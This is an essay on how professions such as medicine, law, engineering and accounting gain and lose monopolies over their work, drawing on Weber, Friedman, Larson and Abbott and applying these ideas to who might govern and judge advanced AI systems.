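# Professional monopolies and the control of advanced AI: how expert occupations close their ranks and how they have been opened

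## What is a professional monopoly?

A professional monopoly is an occupation's exclusive right to do a kind of work. The occupation's members usually also decide who may join them and whether a colleague has done the job badly. Medicine and law are the standard examples. Sociologists and economists have studied such monopolies for most of a century, asking how occupations get them, how they lose them and whether they benefit the public.

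That research bears on a newer problem. Advanced AI may be dangerous, and few people understand it well enough to say how dangerous a given system is. If those few also became the only people with the authority to judge AI systems, outsiders might be unable to remove them. Patients have long faced a smaller version of this problem, because someone who suspects that a surgeon botched an operation needs another surgeon to confirm it.

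### Social closure

The basic idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His *Open and Closed Relationships* (1947), which reached English readers long after his death, calls a relationship open when its rules exclude nobody who wants to take part and is able to. A relationship is closed when the rules keep some people out, limit their participation or set conditions on it. Existing members prefer openness while they expect to gain from newcomers, and closure once they expect to gain more from a monopoly. The same group can therefore switch between the two, as medieval guilds did when they recruited members for security at some times and restricted membership to protect its value at others. Weber's list of methods for restricting entry is still familiar and includes qualifying tests, periods of probation and election by existing members. He also thought closure was a matter of degree,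 with a ticketed theater audience near one end and a secret cult at the other.

Later sociologists named this process social closure, in which a group keeps an advantage for itself by restricting who may share it. *Professional Closure Beyond State Authorization* (Harrits, 2014) credits the British sociologist Frank Parkin with making a coherent theory of it in 1979. Parkin divided closure into exclusion, in which a group keeps out those below it, and usurpation, in which a group tries to take a share from those above it. Baehr's encyclopedia entry *Social Closure* describes usurpation as a counterstrategy. A medical association that keeps untrained healers out of practice is engaged in exclusion. Nurses who campaign for the right to prescribe drugs are engaged in usurpation, and they may also be excluding care assistants from nursing.

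Raymond Murphy, a Canadian sociologist, thought that Weber's successors had neglected how rules of closure depend on one another. Murphy's *Social Closure*, first published in 1988, treats private property and Communist Party rule as cases of one phenomenon. In his scheme, each society has a principal rule of exclusion that the state ultimately backs with force, and other rules derive from it or depend on it. Professional credentials depend on such backing, since a diploma keeps people out only because courts, employers or insurers act on it. Murphy was writing about domination in general, but his argument suggests that anyone who wants to open a profession should first find out who supplies the backing, because whoever supplies it can withdraw it.

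Most research on professions has assumed that a professional monopoly must be backed by law, which Harrits argues is narrower than what Weber had in mind. She analyzed survey answers from 3,441 students on 16 professional degree programs in Denmark, looking for social closure (a concentration of wealth and education in the students' families), cultural closure (a shared highbrow lifestyle and a strong occupational identity), and legal closure (a legal monopoly for graduates). Social and cultural closure overlapped somewhat, while legal closure followed a rather different pattern. Fewer than a third of those invited responded, and students are only a stand-in for practitioners, so the result is suggestive at best. It does fit the idea that an occupation can be hard to enter even when no law restricts entry.

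### Four degrees of protection

Legal control over an occupation can be light or heavy. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished three levels of control, and the absence of control makes a fourth.

Under open practice, people enter and leave an occupation without anyone's permission, as dog walkers do in most places. *Licensing, Occupational*, an encyclopedia entry, calls this the rule of free choice. Registration requires practitioners to put their names on an official list, but the keeper of the list cannot refuse them. Friedman's example was the taxi driver, whose displayed number lets a robbed passenger identify him afterward. Certification restricts the use of a title but not the work. When Friedman wrote, anyone in most American states could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put "CPA" after their names.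 Licensing restricts the work itself. Where the law requires a barber's license, someone who cuts hair for money without one risks a fine or even jail.

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) warns that American states use these labels inconsistently, which makes comparison difficult. A "registered nurse", for instance, effectively holds a license.

Friedman explains why the step from certification to license matters most. If certified accountants set their entrance standards too high, their numbers fall and their fees rise, and at some point customers turn to uncertified accountants, which limits what certified accountants can charge. A license removes that limit. It also removes critics, because the people it shuts out have to find other occupations and lose interest in fighting the rule. Friedman expected every scheme to move from registration to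 certification to license, since the people who care most about the rules are those already in the occupation.

### License and mandate

A strong profession has more than legal permission to do its work. Everett Hughes, who led the study of occupations at the University of Chicago from the late 1930s, said it has a license and a mandate, terms that Schneewind explains in *The Social Drama of Daily Work* (2024). For Hughes, a license was society's agreement that an occupation may do certain work, take payment for it and decide who is qualified. This is broader than the legal permission Friedman meant, because custom can grant it as well as law. A mandate is the further claim to tell everyone else how to act, and even how to think, on matters in the occupation's field.

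Schneewind illustrates the difference between license and mandate with the building of a royal fortress, a case she takes from the historian Eric Ash. The master stonemasons had license, because they knew how to build a wall and the king paid them to do it. The engineers who designed the fortress had a mandate. They claimed to understand the geometry behind it and the latest foreign methods, and so they had a say in how the king should fortify. Mandates vary in reach. Some occupations seek only some freedom in how they do their own work. A physician's mandate extends to the working conditions of nurses and technicians. Hughes's extreme case was the priesthood in strongly Catholic countries, which controlled what whole populations believed.

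An occupation can claim a mandate and fail to get it. Howard Becker, a student of Hughes's and a musician himself, studied jazz players in Chicago dance halls in the 1940s. They held that only musicians could judge music, and they put the piano and chairs between themselves and the dance floor to keep the audience from making requests. But the audience was paying, and it still wanted simple tunes with a clear beat. Mandates probably hold best where outsiders can't judge the work for themselves. A patient is much less able to tell whether an operation was necessary than a dancer is to tell whether the evening is enjoyable.

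Clients can follow experts' advice without being convinced by it. Schneewind reports the sociologist Eliot Freidson's list of reasons why clients do as professionals advise. Some clients need a signature or a drug that only the professional can supply. Others already agreed with the advice, have faith in the profession itself, or are told they can go elsewhere when they have no alternative. The professional persuades the client that the advice is good in only one of Freidson's cases.

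### Do professions earn their privileges or win them?

Until about 1970, most sociologists thought that professions earned their position. The leading statement of this view is *Professions* (1968), an encyclopedia article by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, which gives three criteria for a full profession. Members must have formal training that some institution has tested, and they must have skill in applying it. The third and most important criterion is that the profession must have some institutional means of making sure that members use their competence in socially responsible ways. Sociologists call this a functionalist account because it explains an institution by what it does for society.

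The case for professional monopoly is that clients often cannot judge the work they are buying. A sick person cannot judge a treatment beforehand and often cannot judge it afterward, so customers cannot reliably punish bad work by leaving, even where mistakes do the most harm. Only other practitioners can check the work, so society lets the profession govern itself and expects it to police its members honestly in return. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, trace this idea back to Émile Durkheim, who hoped that self-governing occupations would curb the selfishness he saw in capitalism. They also quote T. H. Marshall's view from 1939 that the professional takes pay in order to work and does not work in order to get paid. Parsons made a stronger case the same year, one that does not depend on professionals being unusually selfless. He argued that doctors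 and businessmen want much the same things, including success and standing, but pursue them under different rules.

The opposing view is that occupations win privilege by organizing for it. Its best-known form is Magali Larson's idea of the professional project, which Muzio and Kirkpatrick, in *Introduction* (2011), summarize as a systematic attempt to turn scarce knowledge and skill into secure rewards. Friedman had already made what may be the best argument for this view, based on who asks for licensing. The people who petition a legislature to license plumbing are usually plumbers, and rarely customers harmed by bad plumbers. Barbers think about barbering every working day, while their customers spend little on haircuts and will not travel to the state capital to testify about them, so the legislature hears mainly from barbers. Once licensing is in place, the occupation tends to run it.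 Friedman cites the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that 75 percent of American licensing boards were made up entirely of licensed practitioners of the occupation they regulated.

Functionalists also have trouble explaining what licensing rules require. Maryland's legislature passed a law requiring new barbers to study the histology of hair, skin and nerves, which the state's courts struck down. In 1952 Texas made pharmacists swear that they were not Communists. *Measuring Occupational Regulation by Government* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2015) includes a 2004 count by the Council of State Governments, which found that over 800 occupations were licensed in at least one state but only 65 in every state. If danger to the public drove licensing, we would expect the states to agree more about which occupations to license.

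Still, a rule can do good even if a self-interested lobby asked for it. Friedman himself acknowledged one argument for licensing physicians, which is that an incompetent physician might set off an epidemic. Certification alone would not protect the neighbors who fall ill, because they did not choose that physician. He thought this argument had some force but that advocates of licensing seldom relied on it.

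Weber would probably not have chosen between the two accounts. He put the maintenance of quality first among the motives for closing a group, and said it was usually mixed with an interest in scarce advantages. If he was right, a profession's members can sincerely care about standards while building a monopoly, so their sincerity is poor evidence about whether they are building one.

### Trustees and experts

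Professionals have also changed how they justify their position. In *Professional Responsibility in an Age of Experts and Large Organizations*, the American sociologist Steven Brint describes an older ideal of "social trustee professionalism", which he dates mainly to 1880–1930. Professionals then presented themselves as guardians of some public good, such as health or justice, with duties beyond earning their fee. By the 1960s this ideal had largely given way to "expert professionalism", in which professionals offer specialized skill to whoever employs them. Brint's model of the expert is Robert McNamara, who brought statistical control to the Ford Motor Company and later ran the US Department of Defense.

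Brint and Charles Levy tested for this change in speeches that the leaders of ten professional associations gave between 1875 and 1995. Up to the Great Depression, speakers most often appealed to their profession's service to civilization, well ahead of its technical achievements. By the last quarter-century of the study, social and cultural themes made up only about a quarter of the total, and speakers talked more about committees and membership. Chemists and mechanical engineers had shown little interest in social and cultural themes even at the start. The speeches are decent evidence of what leaders felt they had to claim for their profession, but weak evidence of how its members behaved, since a president has good reason to flatter the members he is addressing.

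Brint attributes the decline partly to governments and large employers, which began to act for clients against the professionals, as when American health maintenance organizations set out to control doctors' charges. It is hard for professionals to keep claiming to be trustees once somebody else seems to look after the client better. Brint thinks the trustee ideal can shape how people work and is not just a cover for self-interest. But the ideal raises a difficulty, because a trustee for the public claims to act for people who never hired him and may have no way to dismiss him, whereas an employer can dismiss an expert for hire.

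### The AI safety field and stewardship

The AI safety field consists of the people and organizations that study, test or reduce the dangers of advanced AI, meaning the most capable AI systems and those likely to follow them. They include companies that build these systems, universities, nonprofit groups and government institutes, and the people who work for them. One person might test whether a model will help a user make a weapon, while another drafts the rules under which a company may release it. Most of this is open practice in the sense above, since AI safety research as such requires no license and anyone may use the title. But a company can choose which outsiders may examine a system before its release, which is closure by Weber's definition even though no statute requires it.

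Stewardship of advanced AI would mean controlling it on behalf of others, including the power to decide who controls it next. A tester examines a system and reports what it does. A steward would also decide whether anyone may build the system, who may use it and how much risk is acceptable, which are questions of mandate. Hughes and Weber did not write about AI, so applying their terms to it is an inference, but Weber's remarks on succession fit closely. He observed that if members of a closed group may hand their places to anyone they please, the group becomes to that extent open again, unless existing members must approve each newcomer. Stewards who chose their own successors would hold that power of approval without sharing it with the public they acted for.

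## How does an occupation turn knowledge into a protected market?

Magali Larson came to this question as a doctoral student in the early 1970s, when she followed a failed attempt to unionize architects who earned little and could lose their jobs overnight. One objection the organizers heard was that joining a union was "unprofessional". Sociologists could tell Larson that professions were special because they met important needs and enjoyed public trust, but not how they had become so. *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) was her answer, a comparative history of England and the United States built around the idea of the professional project. In *Professions Today* (2018), she restated the argument and listed what she thought was wrong with it.

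### The professional project, step by step

In Larson's account, the state left most markets for services in nineteenth-century England and America fairly open, and reformers in several occupations wanted protection from competition. But they had no uniform product to sell. A soap maker can make identical bars and brand them, but a legal service depends on the lawyer who provides it, so an occupation that wants a recognizable product has to standardize its people. Larson calls this "the production of producers". In practice, formal training that ended in a certificate replaced apprenticeship as the main way in.

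The next step is to win cognitive exclusiveness, which means that the public and the state accept that only this group's knowledge counts for the task. Larson writes of "negotiating" it because, in her view, knowing more than rivals has never been enough to beat them. Orthodox physicians and homeopaths competed fiercely for patients in the nineteenth century, and she argues that the orthodox side did not win by showing that its treatments worked better.

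Then the reformers go to the state. Every seller claims to be superior, so someone outside the market has to certify that one kind of seller is. A plea for higher incomes would not persuade a legislature, so the reformers appeal to principles from outside the market, such as the idea that everyone has needs that the community must meet. Larson found reformers appealing to the state even in England and the United States, where governments were reluctant to interfere in trade.

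In return, the occupation gets a sheltered market. The credential now leads to a position with a respectable living and social standing, and people without the credential find that position hard to reach.

The steps depend on one another more than this order suggests. Recruits will not accept longer and more expensive training unless it leads to a protected position, but an occupation has little to show a legislature until some recruits have completed the training. An occupation can get stuck at this point, but if it gets past it, the arrangement largely maintains itself. Later entrants to medicine, for example, see the required course simply as the way to become a doctor, and they sustain the arrangement by enrolling. Larson says they do this inadvertently, so a monopoly can last for generations even if few members intend to defend it.

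### Why medicine succeeded and engineering did not

Larson names seven resources that affect whether a project succeeds: the nature of the service, the type of market, the type of clientele, the knowledge base, how formal and uniform the training is, the power relations around the market, and the profession's fit with the dominant ideology. She worked them out by comparing medicine with engineering, partly because she thought sociologists had paid too much attention to medicine.

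Knowledge alone does not secure a protected market for an occupation. Engineers did not secure one, although Larson thinks that in the nineteenth century they had a better claim to a scientific basis than physicians did. Demand for engineers also far exceeded supply, and the people who devise new machines are naturally the ones who understand them. But their buyers were large, powerful employers, and a company that hires hundreds of engineers can decide for itself what training it wants and can promote a clever mechanic.

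Medicine had the better market. Its clients were unorganized individuals, none of whom could set terms for the profession. Everyone could understand its purpose, and governments and people of every class cared about it. Demand for its services was potentially limitless. The hospital gave doctors a common base and helped them see themselves as one group. Knowledge also mattered, since medicine gained its well-protected market only after it had accepted the discoveries of bacteriology and had effective results to show. By then the market already favored it. The reform of American medical schools around the Flexner Report of 1910 came at this late stage.

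The two occupations differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that the clientele was decisive. Larson mentions a better test, in which the profession stays the same and the buyer changes. England created a national health system in 1948, and she says the power of English medicine has changed dramatically since then, with doctors moving closer to the position of salaried specialists in a bureaucracy. But American doctors also moved into large bureaucratic hospitals, and their profession as a whole kept its dominance. Working for an organization does not seem to be enough to weaken a profession. It probably matters more whether the organization can turn to someone else, and American nurses, despite their added training and duties, have not become an alternative to doctors.

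Meiksins and Smith (1993), in *Organizing Engineering Work*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Japan, and found that engineers had failed to close their profession in all six. They describe four ways of organizing technical work. Under craft organization, engineers learn on the job and rank as the top layer of manual labor. Under managerial organization, they have university training and count as part of management, but firms may still call someone without a degree an engineer. Corporatist organization plays down occupational differences in favor of loyalty to the firm. Engineers come closest to closure under estate organization, in which highly trained engineers reserve the best technical posts for people with their credentials and hold down their own numbers. Employers then run short of technical workers and press for other ways to produce them, such as shorter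 courses or shop-floor training, so the elite ends up sharing the field, and to some extent the title, with people it wanted to keep out.

A buyer who needs many experts and can help create them will therefore tend to undo a restriction on supply. This suggests that AI safety staff employed by the laboratories are in a position more like that of engineers than physicians, however rare their knowledge is.

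### The software engineers who did not want a license

Software engineering is a good test of Larson's account because a state offered its guarantee early and few software engineers took it up. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a distinct discipline, and Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. Speed (1999), a former executive director of the board, explains the rules in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* No suitable examination existed, so the board admitted only very experienced people. An applicant needed an approved degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references (five from licensed engineers).

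Texas law barred anyone without a license or an exemption from practicing software engineering, which covered software for things like power systems and mechanical devices. Someone who wrote accounting software needed no license but broke the law by calling the work engineering. The law had a very wide exemption for engineers who worked only for a full-time employer, on that employer's own facilities or products, as long as they did not use the title outside the company. Speed notes that these engineers are the largest class in the country.

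Texas asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, and the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineering body, to help with a licensing examination. The ACM's governing council refused in May 1999 and withdrew from the work. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the council's reasons. Texas officials had told an ACM panel that the purpose of licensing was public safety, and the panel concluded that nobody knew how to write a test that would assure it. Programs have no equivalent of a building code. The Texas scheme also applied to consultants but left out the employees of companies that make safety-critical systems. Some council members suspected that bodies funded by engineers' license fees saw programmers as a new source of income. A minority of the panel thought licensing was inevitable and that the ACM would do better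 to help shape it.

The ACM went further in June 2000, when it left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society to develop software engineering as a profession. It left because its council thought the committee had become too absorbed in licensing. ACM (2002) also objected on practical grounds that the only route to a license was the general system for professional engineers, which tests candidates on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.

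The ACM turned down an offer of what Larson calls cognitive exclusiveness, saying that its members did not yet know enough to deserve it. American physicians had sought exclusiveness before they knew enough. The refusal is some evidence against the view that every occupation takes whatever monopoly it can get, though many ACM members were academics and company employees who had little to gain from a license.

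Two professors at Rice University in Houston had opposed licensing software engineers because they feared it would freeze the computer science curriculum. Four years after Texas began licensing, their article in Communications of the ACM, *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, reported "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, and the only change they could point to at Rice was that they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction". Their explanation is close to Larson's. Civil engineering is the only branch where many engineers seek a license, and civil engineers often sell their services directly to governments and the public. Independent programmers mostly sell to corporations, which can tell a professional from a charlatan without the state's help.

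Texas closed the experience-only route to licensing for software engineers in 2006, so candidates had to sit an examination in another branch of engineering. From 2007, a consortium of the Texas board, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), IEEE-USA and the IEEE Computer Society campaigned for a national examination in software engineering. Ten state licensing boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the engineering examinations, first offered one in 2013.

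NCEES counted only 81 candidates for the software engineering PE examination over its first five sittings, or about 16 a year for the whole country. NCEES must review any examination that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the examinations held once a year: software engineering had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, while naval architecture and marine engineering had 55 and chemical engineering had 317. In February 2018 the NCEES board decided to drop the software examination after a final sitting in April 2019.

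One explanation is that candidates first had to pass a general examination in engineering fundamentals, for which, as IEEE-USA pointed out, many competent software engineers had no preparation. Tim Miller, who directed examinations at NCEES, gave NSPE another reason, which was that it is hard to get anyone to sit a test where state boards do not regulate the work. British experience suggests that the examination was not the main obstacle. By 1999, Britain had for about a decade let software engineers become Chartered Engineers on the basis of their education, training and experience and a technical interview. Trevor Burridge, a freelance consultant whose account appears alongside Speed's, thought that only a small minority of developers sought chartered status because employers did not ask for it, and that employers did not ask because few people had it. This is one man's impression, but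 it describes an occupation stuck at the point where Larson's steps depend on each other.

The Texas case fits Larson's emphasis on buyers, and it shows that a state guarantee does little when the law exempts most of the people it might have covered. It also fits her account of motive. She thinks occupations seek shelter mainly from excessive competition, and she counts information technology among the new specialties that pay well without much public esteem. Well-paid programmers faced little such competition. But the case does not strongly confirm her theory. Software engineering had a hostile professional society, an unsettled body of knowledge and an awkward examination as well as powerful buyers, and a theory that lists seven resources without weighting them can explain most failures after the fact.

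### What Larson thought she had got wrong

Larson says the greatest flaw of her book is that it is too abstract and general. She relied on other people's histories and did not look closely at what professionals do all day. She also studied only England and the United States, two countries with small civil services and a strong belief in free markets.

Larson also made a mistake that bears directly on the software case. She wrote as if each profession were united from the start and then set out to win its privileges, but she now says that this unity "had to be produced". She cites Elizabeth Popp Berman's study of English medicine before the Medical Act of 1858, which shows that reformers had to work hard to create a single medical profession before they could advance its cause. Software engineers failed to create that unity. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society could not agree on whether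 a license was a good idea, and a legislature has an easy excuse to do nothing when two learned societies disagree.

Larson calls it a "grievous omission" that she ignored how male and how white the classic professions were. The makeup of an occupation could decide whether its project succeeded. German primary school teachers tried to raise their status through better training, as secondary teachers had, but Larson says gender was an obstacle they could not overcome. Social workers in Weimar Germany, also mostly women, made a similar attempt inside a welfare bureaucracy run by men, who easily pushed them aside. Both groups had a plan for training and credentials. The seven resources do not include race or gender, and the German cases suggest that the list is incomplete without them.

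Larson stands by the link between certified training and good positions, and by the comparison of medicine with engineering. She also thinks sociologists should now study what happens when that link weakens, for example when universities train more people to an advanced level than there are posts for.

### Where the state set the examinations

On the European continent, the state often acted before the professions did, and Germany is the clearest case. In the early eighteenth century its rulers had a low opinion of professionals. *Professionalization and Higher Education in Germany* (McClelland, 1982) recounts that the king of Prussia made lawyers wear knee-length black robes so that people could see "the scoundrels coming". By the end of that century, many German states had decided to improve the professions instead. They appointed official boards to examine university graduates in medicine,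 law and theology, and often required a long period of practical training afterward. Governments also discouraged independent professional associations. National associations of attorneys and physicians appeared only in the 1870s, long after the state had begun to regulate how professionals qualified.

German professions gained standing from their closeness to the government, whereas English and American ones proved theirs by governing themselves. When reforms culminating in a national law of 1878 loosened the ties between private attorneys and the German state, the number of attorneys rose, their average income apparently fell, and they complained that they had lost status compared with judges and civil servants. Physicians, uneasy about the partial deregulation of their own profession, kept asking the state to suppress unlicensed healers. Engineers tried and failed to get legal protection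 for the title *Ingenieur*, which is consistent with the record elsewhere. McClelland concludes that a theory built on British and American conditions cannot apply to a bureaucratic and authoritarian society.

State examinations took control of entry away from the profession, so practitioners could not raise the standard simply to reduce competition. But years of study followed by unpaid training still kept out nearly all poor people, and the old professions stayed roughly the same size until about 1870. Officials also scrutinized the political and religious opinions of the professionals they supervised, most of whom worked for the state in some capacity and were easy to intimidate. Anyone who proposes public control of entry as a cure for professional monopoly has to account for how this government used it.

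The contrast has softened since then. McClelland (2008), in *Professionalization*, describes continental Europe as mostly a variation on the same pattern and sees Britain and America moving toward the continental model over time. He notes that states recognize and regulate professions almost everywhere. He suggests measuring how far a profession can set its own standards, which seems a better question than whether it holds an absolute monopoly.

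### Did accountants want a monopoly?

Accounting historians have used Larson's model more than most, but Matthews (2017) thinks it does not fit accountants. In *Accountants and the professional project*, he argues that the only monopoly they required was the exclusive right to a title, such as CA in Britain or CPA in the United States. In Friedman's terms, they wanted certification rather than a license. Matthews also presents evidence that the accounting elite has always recruited heavily from classes below its own, which counts against the view that the entry rules were meant to keep those classes out. He doubts that accountants have gained any social status since they founded their societies.

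Lee (2021), in *Larson and socio-economic closures in public accountancy professionalization*, replies that these criticisms are mostly unfounded. He reads Larson's project as an ideal model, a deliberately simplified pattern that historians have used to introduce and explain events rather than to test anything. He also reviewed three decades of research in leading accounting journals and found phases and acts of closure consistent with Larson.

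If historians never used Larson's model as a test, as Lee argues in defending it, their long agreement with it is weak evidence that it is true. His review has a similar weakness, because Matthews describes the model as the prevailing paradigm in the field, and people looking for acts of closure tend to record them. Matthews has the stronger argument about what accountants asked for. But a title can still close a market if buyers insist on it, though it does little when they don't, as with Britain's chartered software engineers. Whether CA and CPA amounted to a monopoly therefore depends less on what the accountants wanted than on whether their clients felt free to hire anyone else.

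## How do professions win and lose control of a kind of work?

Larson followed one occupation at a time as it dealt with its clients and the state. The American sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), thought competition between occupations mattered more. He saw the professions as a single system in which they compete for jurisdiction, his word for the recognized link between a profession and a kind of work. When one profession gains work, another has usually lost it or left it unattended.

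A contest often starts with a vacancy, which is work that nobody firmly controls. *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006), a law professor's study of a dispute between accountants and lawyers, explains how vacancies arise. A new technology or law can create new work. A social movement can take work away from the people who do it, as temperance campaigners took alcoholism from doctors. A profession that moves into a vacancy may give up some of its old work, which opens another vacancy for neighboring professions. The effects spread this way from one profession to the next and weaken with distance. Professions can also create a vacancy by pushing out whoever controls the work.

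### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, treatment and inference. In diagnosis, the professional turns a client's trouble into a problem that the profession recognizes. In treatment, the professional acts on that problem. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right treatment is not obvious, as when a doctor weighs a patient's age and other illnesses before choosing between surgery and drugs.

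Inference is the hardest of the three for outsiders to take over, as long as nobody has written a rule that leads from problem to solution. Once a rule exists, anyone who can follow it can do the work. Cataloging was once an esoteric skill, but after librarians codified it, the work passed to clerks. *How Professional Actions Connect and Protect* (Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke, 2021) describes something similar in English accounting and law firms that had adopted AI. Software and the technologists who ran it took over jobs such as choosing audit samples and reviewing documents. The accountants and lawyers gave up this early part of diagnosis with little resistance, but continued to interpret the results and decide what to do. AI has become far more capable since then, so professions may no longer be able to rely on keeping inference to themselves.

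Abbott argues that abstract knowledge lets a profession, unlike other trades, take over another group's problem by redefining it in the profession's own terms. He calls this reduction. For example, teachers and social workers used to deal with inattentive children until doctors reclassified inattention as hyperactivity, a medical condition. In a variant called the gradient argument, a profession that handles the extreme form of a problem claims the milder forms as well.

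Knowledge can be too concrete or too abstract to win a profession control of a kind of work. People who get good results but have no general explanation for them have nothing to apply to the next problem, and clients see them as craftsmen. The clergy had the opposite problem. They could give a divine explanation for any trouble, from illness to crime, and prescribe prayer, but they could not show that prayer had brought about a particular recovery. Nnona thinks lawyers found a better level of abstraction by presenting themselves as people who handle cases. Promising "justice" would cover far more of life, but clients could seldom tell whether a lawyer had delivered it.

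### The workplace, public opinion and the law

Professions claim work in three arenas, and Nnona describes a usual order. Newcomers start in the workplace, where they can do some of the job without attracting much attention. They then try to persuade the public that the work naturally belongs to them, and finally ask a legislature or court to recognize what they already do.

Courts and voters sometimes disagree about who may do a kind of work. After Arizona's supreme court took a restrictive view of who could practice law, the state's voters voted more than four to one in 1962 to amend the constitution so that real estate agents and title insurers could prepare the documents for home sales.

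Practice differs most from the law in the workplace. In an office, work often goes to whoever is available and able to do it, while legislators and the public tend to picture a lone doctor or lawyer with clearly defined duties. Assistants learn the work by watching, and busy professionals are glad to hand some of it over. Abbott's *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an earlier study of lawyers, cites an estimate that England had about 75,000 solicitors' managing clerks in 1939, or about five for every solicitor (a later estimate is much lower). The study also lists agreements that American lawyers reached between 1937 and 1944 with collection agencies, insurance adjusters, trust companies and others. Lawyers counted these agreements among their chief achievements, but practitioners in the other occupations ignored them, at least at state level.

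### How disputes come to rest

Abbott calls the outcome of a dispute a settlement, and settlements vary in how much control they give the winner. Under full jurisdiction, one profession has the work to itself. American accountants, for example, came to have full jurisdiction over auditing company accounts. Under subordination, another occupation does part of the work at the profession's direction. Florence Nightingale wanted nursing to be an independent profession that would run the hospital, but doctors brought it under their supervision.

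In a division of labor, each profession has its own part of a shared task. English solicitors dealt with clients and prepared cases, and barristers argued them in the higher courts. In the 1990s the rules changed to let solicitors argue there too. *Trials of Strength*, a study done about two years later, found that very few were willing to, apparently because both sides had grown used to the old division. Most software engineers in Texas also left a new legal right unused.

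Intellectual control means one profession keeps command of the theory while others do much of the practice. American psychiatrists had roughly this kind of control over psychotherapy in the mid-twentieth century. They dominated its theory and leading training institutes, while psychologists and social workers saw many of the patients.

Advisory control is weaker, because the adviser may interpret a matter but another profession decides it. In 1843 doctors testified at a London trial that Daniel M'Naghten was insane when he shot the prime minister's private secretary, and the jury acquitted him. After a public outcry, the judges set out the legal test of insanity themselves. Doctors could still testify, but the courts kept the decision. An outside tester likewise has advisory control at most if an AI company is free to ignore its findings.

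Professions can also divide a field by client, but a profession that leaves its less profitable clients to another group may help that group become a competitor. English physicians concentrated on the middle and upper classes and left many other patients to surgeons and apothecaries, whom they looked down on. Treating those patients gave the surgeons and apothecaries experience and a following, and by the end of the nineteenth century they had won a share of medicine as a whole.

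### Who took charge of personal problems?

The contest Abbott knew best was over "personal problems", his term for the worries, griefs and family troubles of ordinary life. In the 1850s and 1860s, Americans who sought help with these outside the family mostly went to a minister. Ministers offered comfort and advice but had no separate theory of such troubles, which they explained through religion, as they did everything else.

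Neurologists made the first serious bid for the work. Some had studied nerve injuries during the Civil War and now needed civilian patients. In 1869 George Beard, a New York neurologist, began to promote the diagnosis of neurasthenia, an exhaustion of the nervous system that he later blamed on modern life. This was a case of reduction, because the diagnosis turned worry and fatigue into symptoms of a bodily disease. The treatments were also bodily, including mild electric currents and a "rest cure" that kept patients in bed for weeks. But nobody could find any exhaustion in the nerves, so the neurologists could not show that their treatments acted on the cause.

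Some ministers then tried to win the work back. In 1906 Elwood Worcester, the rector of Emmanuel Church in Boston, began to offer psychotherapy there with another minister, Samuel McComb, and a physician, Isador Coriat. *Mental Healing and the Emmanuel Movement*, a review of the book they published in 1908, discussed their work both as a criticism of medicine and as propaganda for the Church. The movement left diagnosis to physicians, who examined applicants before the ministers treated them. Many doctors soon objected to clergymen giving treatment at all, and the movement lost much of its medical support.

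Psychiatrists, meanwhile, were looking beyond the asylums where most of them worked. Adolf Meyer, the most influential American psychiatrist of the time, taught that mental illness was a failure to adjust to one's circumstances. Since almost anyone can be a little maladjusted, psychiatrists could now make a gradient argument, claiming that if they understood the insane, they also understood people who were merely unhappy. Sigmund Freud, who lectured in Massachusetts in 1909, offered a theory that traced everyday anxieties to hidden conflicts, and a talking treatment to uncover them. Whether or not it worked, his followers had a treatment based on their diagnosis, which the neurologists lacked.

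Abbott titles the end of the story "The Clergy Surrender". In 1925 Anton Boisen, a minister who had himself been a patient in a mental hospital, began training theology students in one, and other hospitals took up the idea. Ministers kept counseling their parishioners, but more and more of them used ideas they had learned from psychiatrists and psychologists.

Psychiatrists soon had to share the field with psychologists, whom Nnona follows through all three arenas. The psychologists started by giving mental tests, then used the universities to argue for a larger part in diagnosis and treatment, and eventually won insurance payments and government recognition as independent providers.

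The boundaries between professions are still uneven. According to Church Law & Tax, every American state regulates psychology and counseling, but ministers may counsel members of their own congregations, so the boundary depends on the client. Griffith and Young discuss the case of Kenneth Nally, who killed himself while under the care of clergy. His parents sued the pastors for negligence in their counseling, and California's supreme court ruled for the church in 1988. In 2005 Goodman, a New York judge, considered whether psychologists and social workers may diagnose mental disorders that could have a physical cause.

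The case fits the theory closely but is weak evidence for it. A later review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, points out that Abbott developed his model from his doctoral research on the rise of psychiatry.

### Accountants against lawyers

The long dispute between accountants and lawyers is a somewhat better test, although Nnona uses the theory only to interpret the dispute. British accountants started with bankruptcies, listing what the bankrupt owned and owed. When better management reduced the number of failures, they moved into annual audits, arguing that people who dealt with failed businesses could help healthy ones avoid failing. Some later brought their skills and ambitions to the United States.

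Congress created work that no profession controlled when it taxed corporate income in 1909 and individual income in 1913. Most lawyers thought tax was a job for accountants, and they already had plenty of corporate work. Accountants understood depreciation and accruals, so they took on much of the routine tax work. Lawyers became more interested in the 1920s and 1930s, as the law grew complicated and the courts added doctrines. They took over the litigation and the hard questions of interpretation. Nonlawyers could appear in the Tax Court if they passed an examination, but accountants seldom did. Nnona attributes this to their reputation as business advisers, which gave the public no reason to think they would be good at arguing a case.

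The two professions' national bodies reached an agreement in 1944, but the boundary gradually wore away in the workplace. In large companies, chief financial officers increasingly bought the tax advice, and they were often accountants who tended to hire other accountants. By 2000 the five largest accounting firms employed about 5,000 lawyers, by one estimate, and called them consultants.

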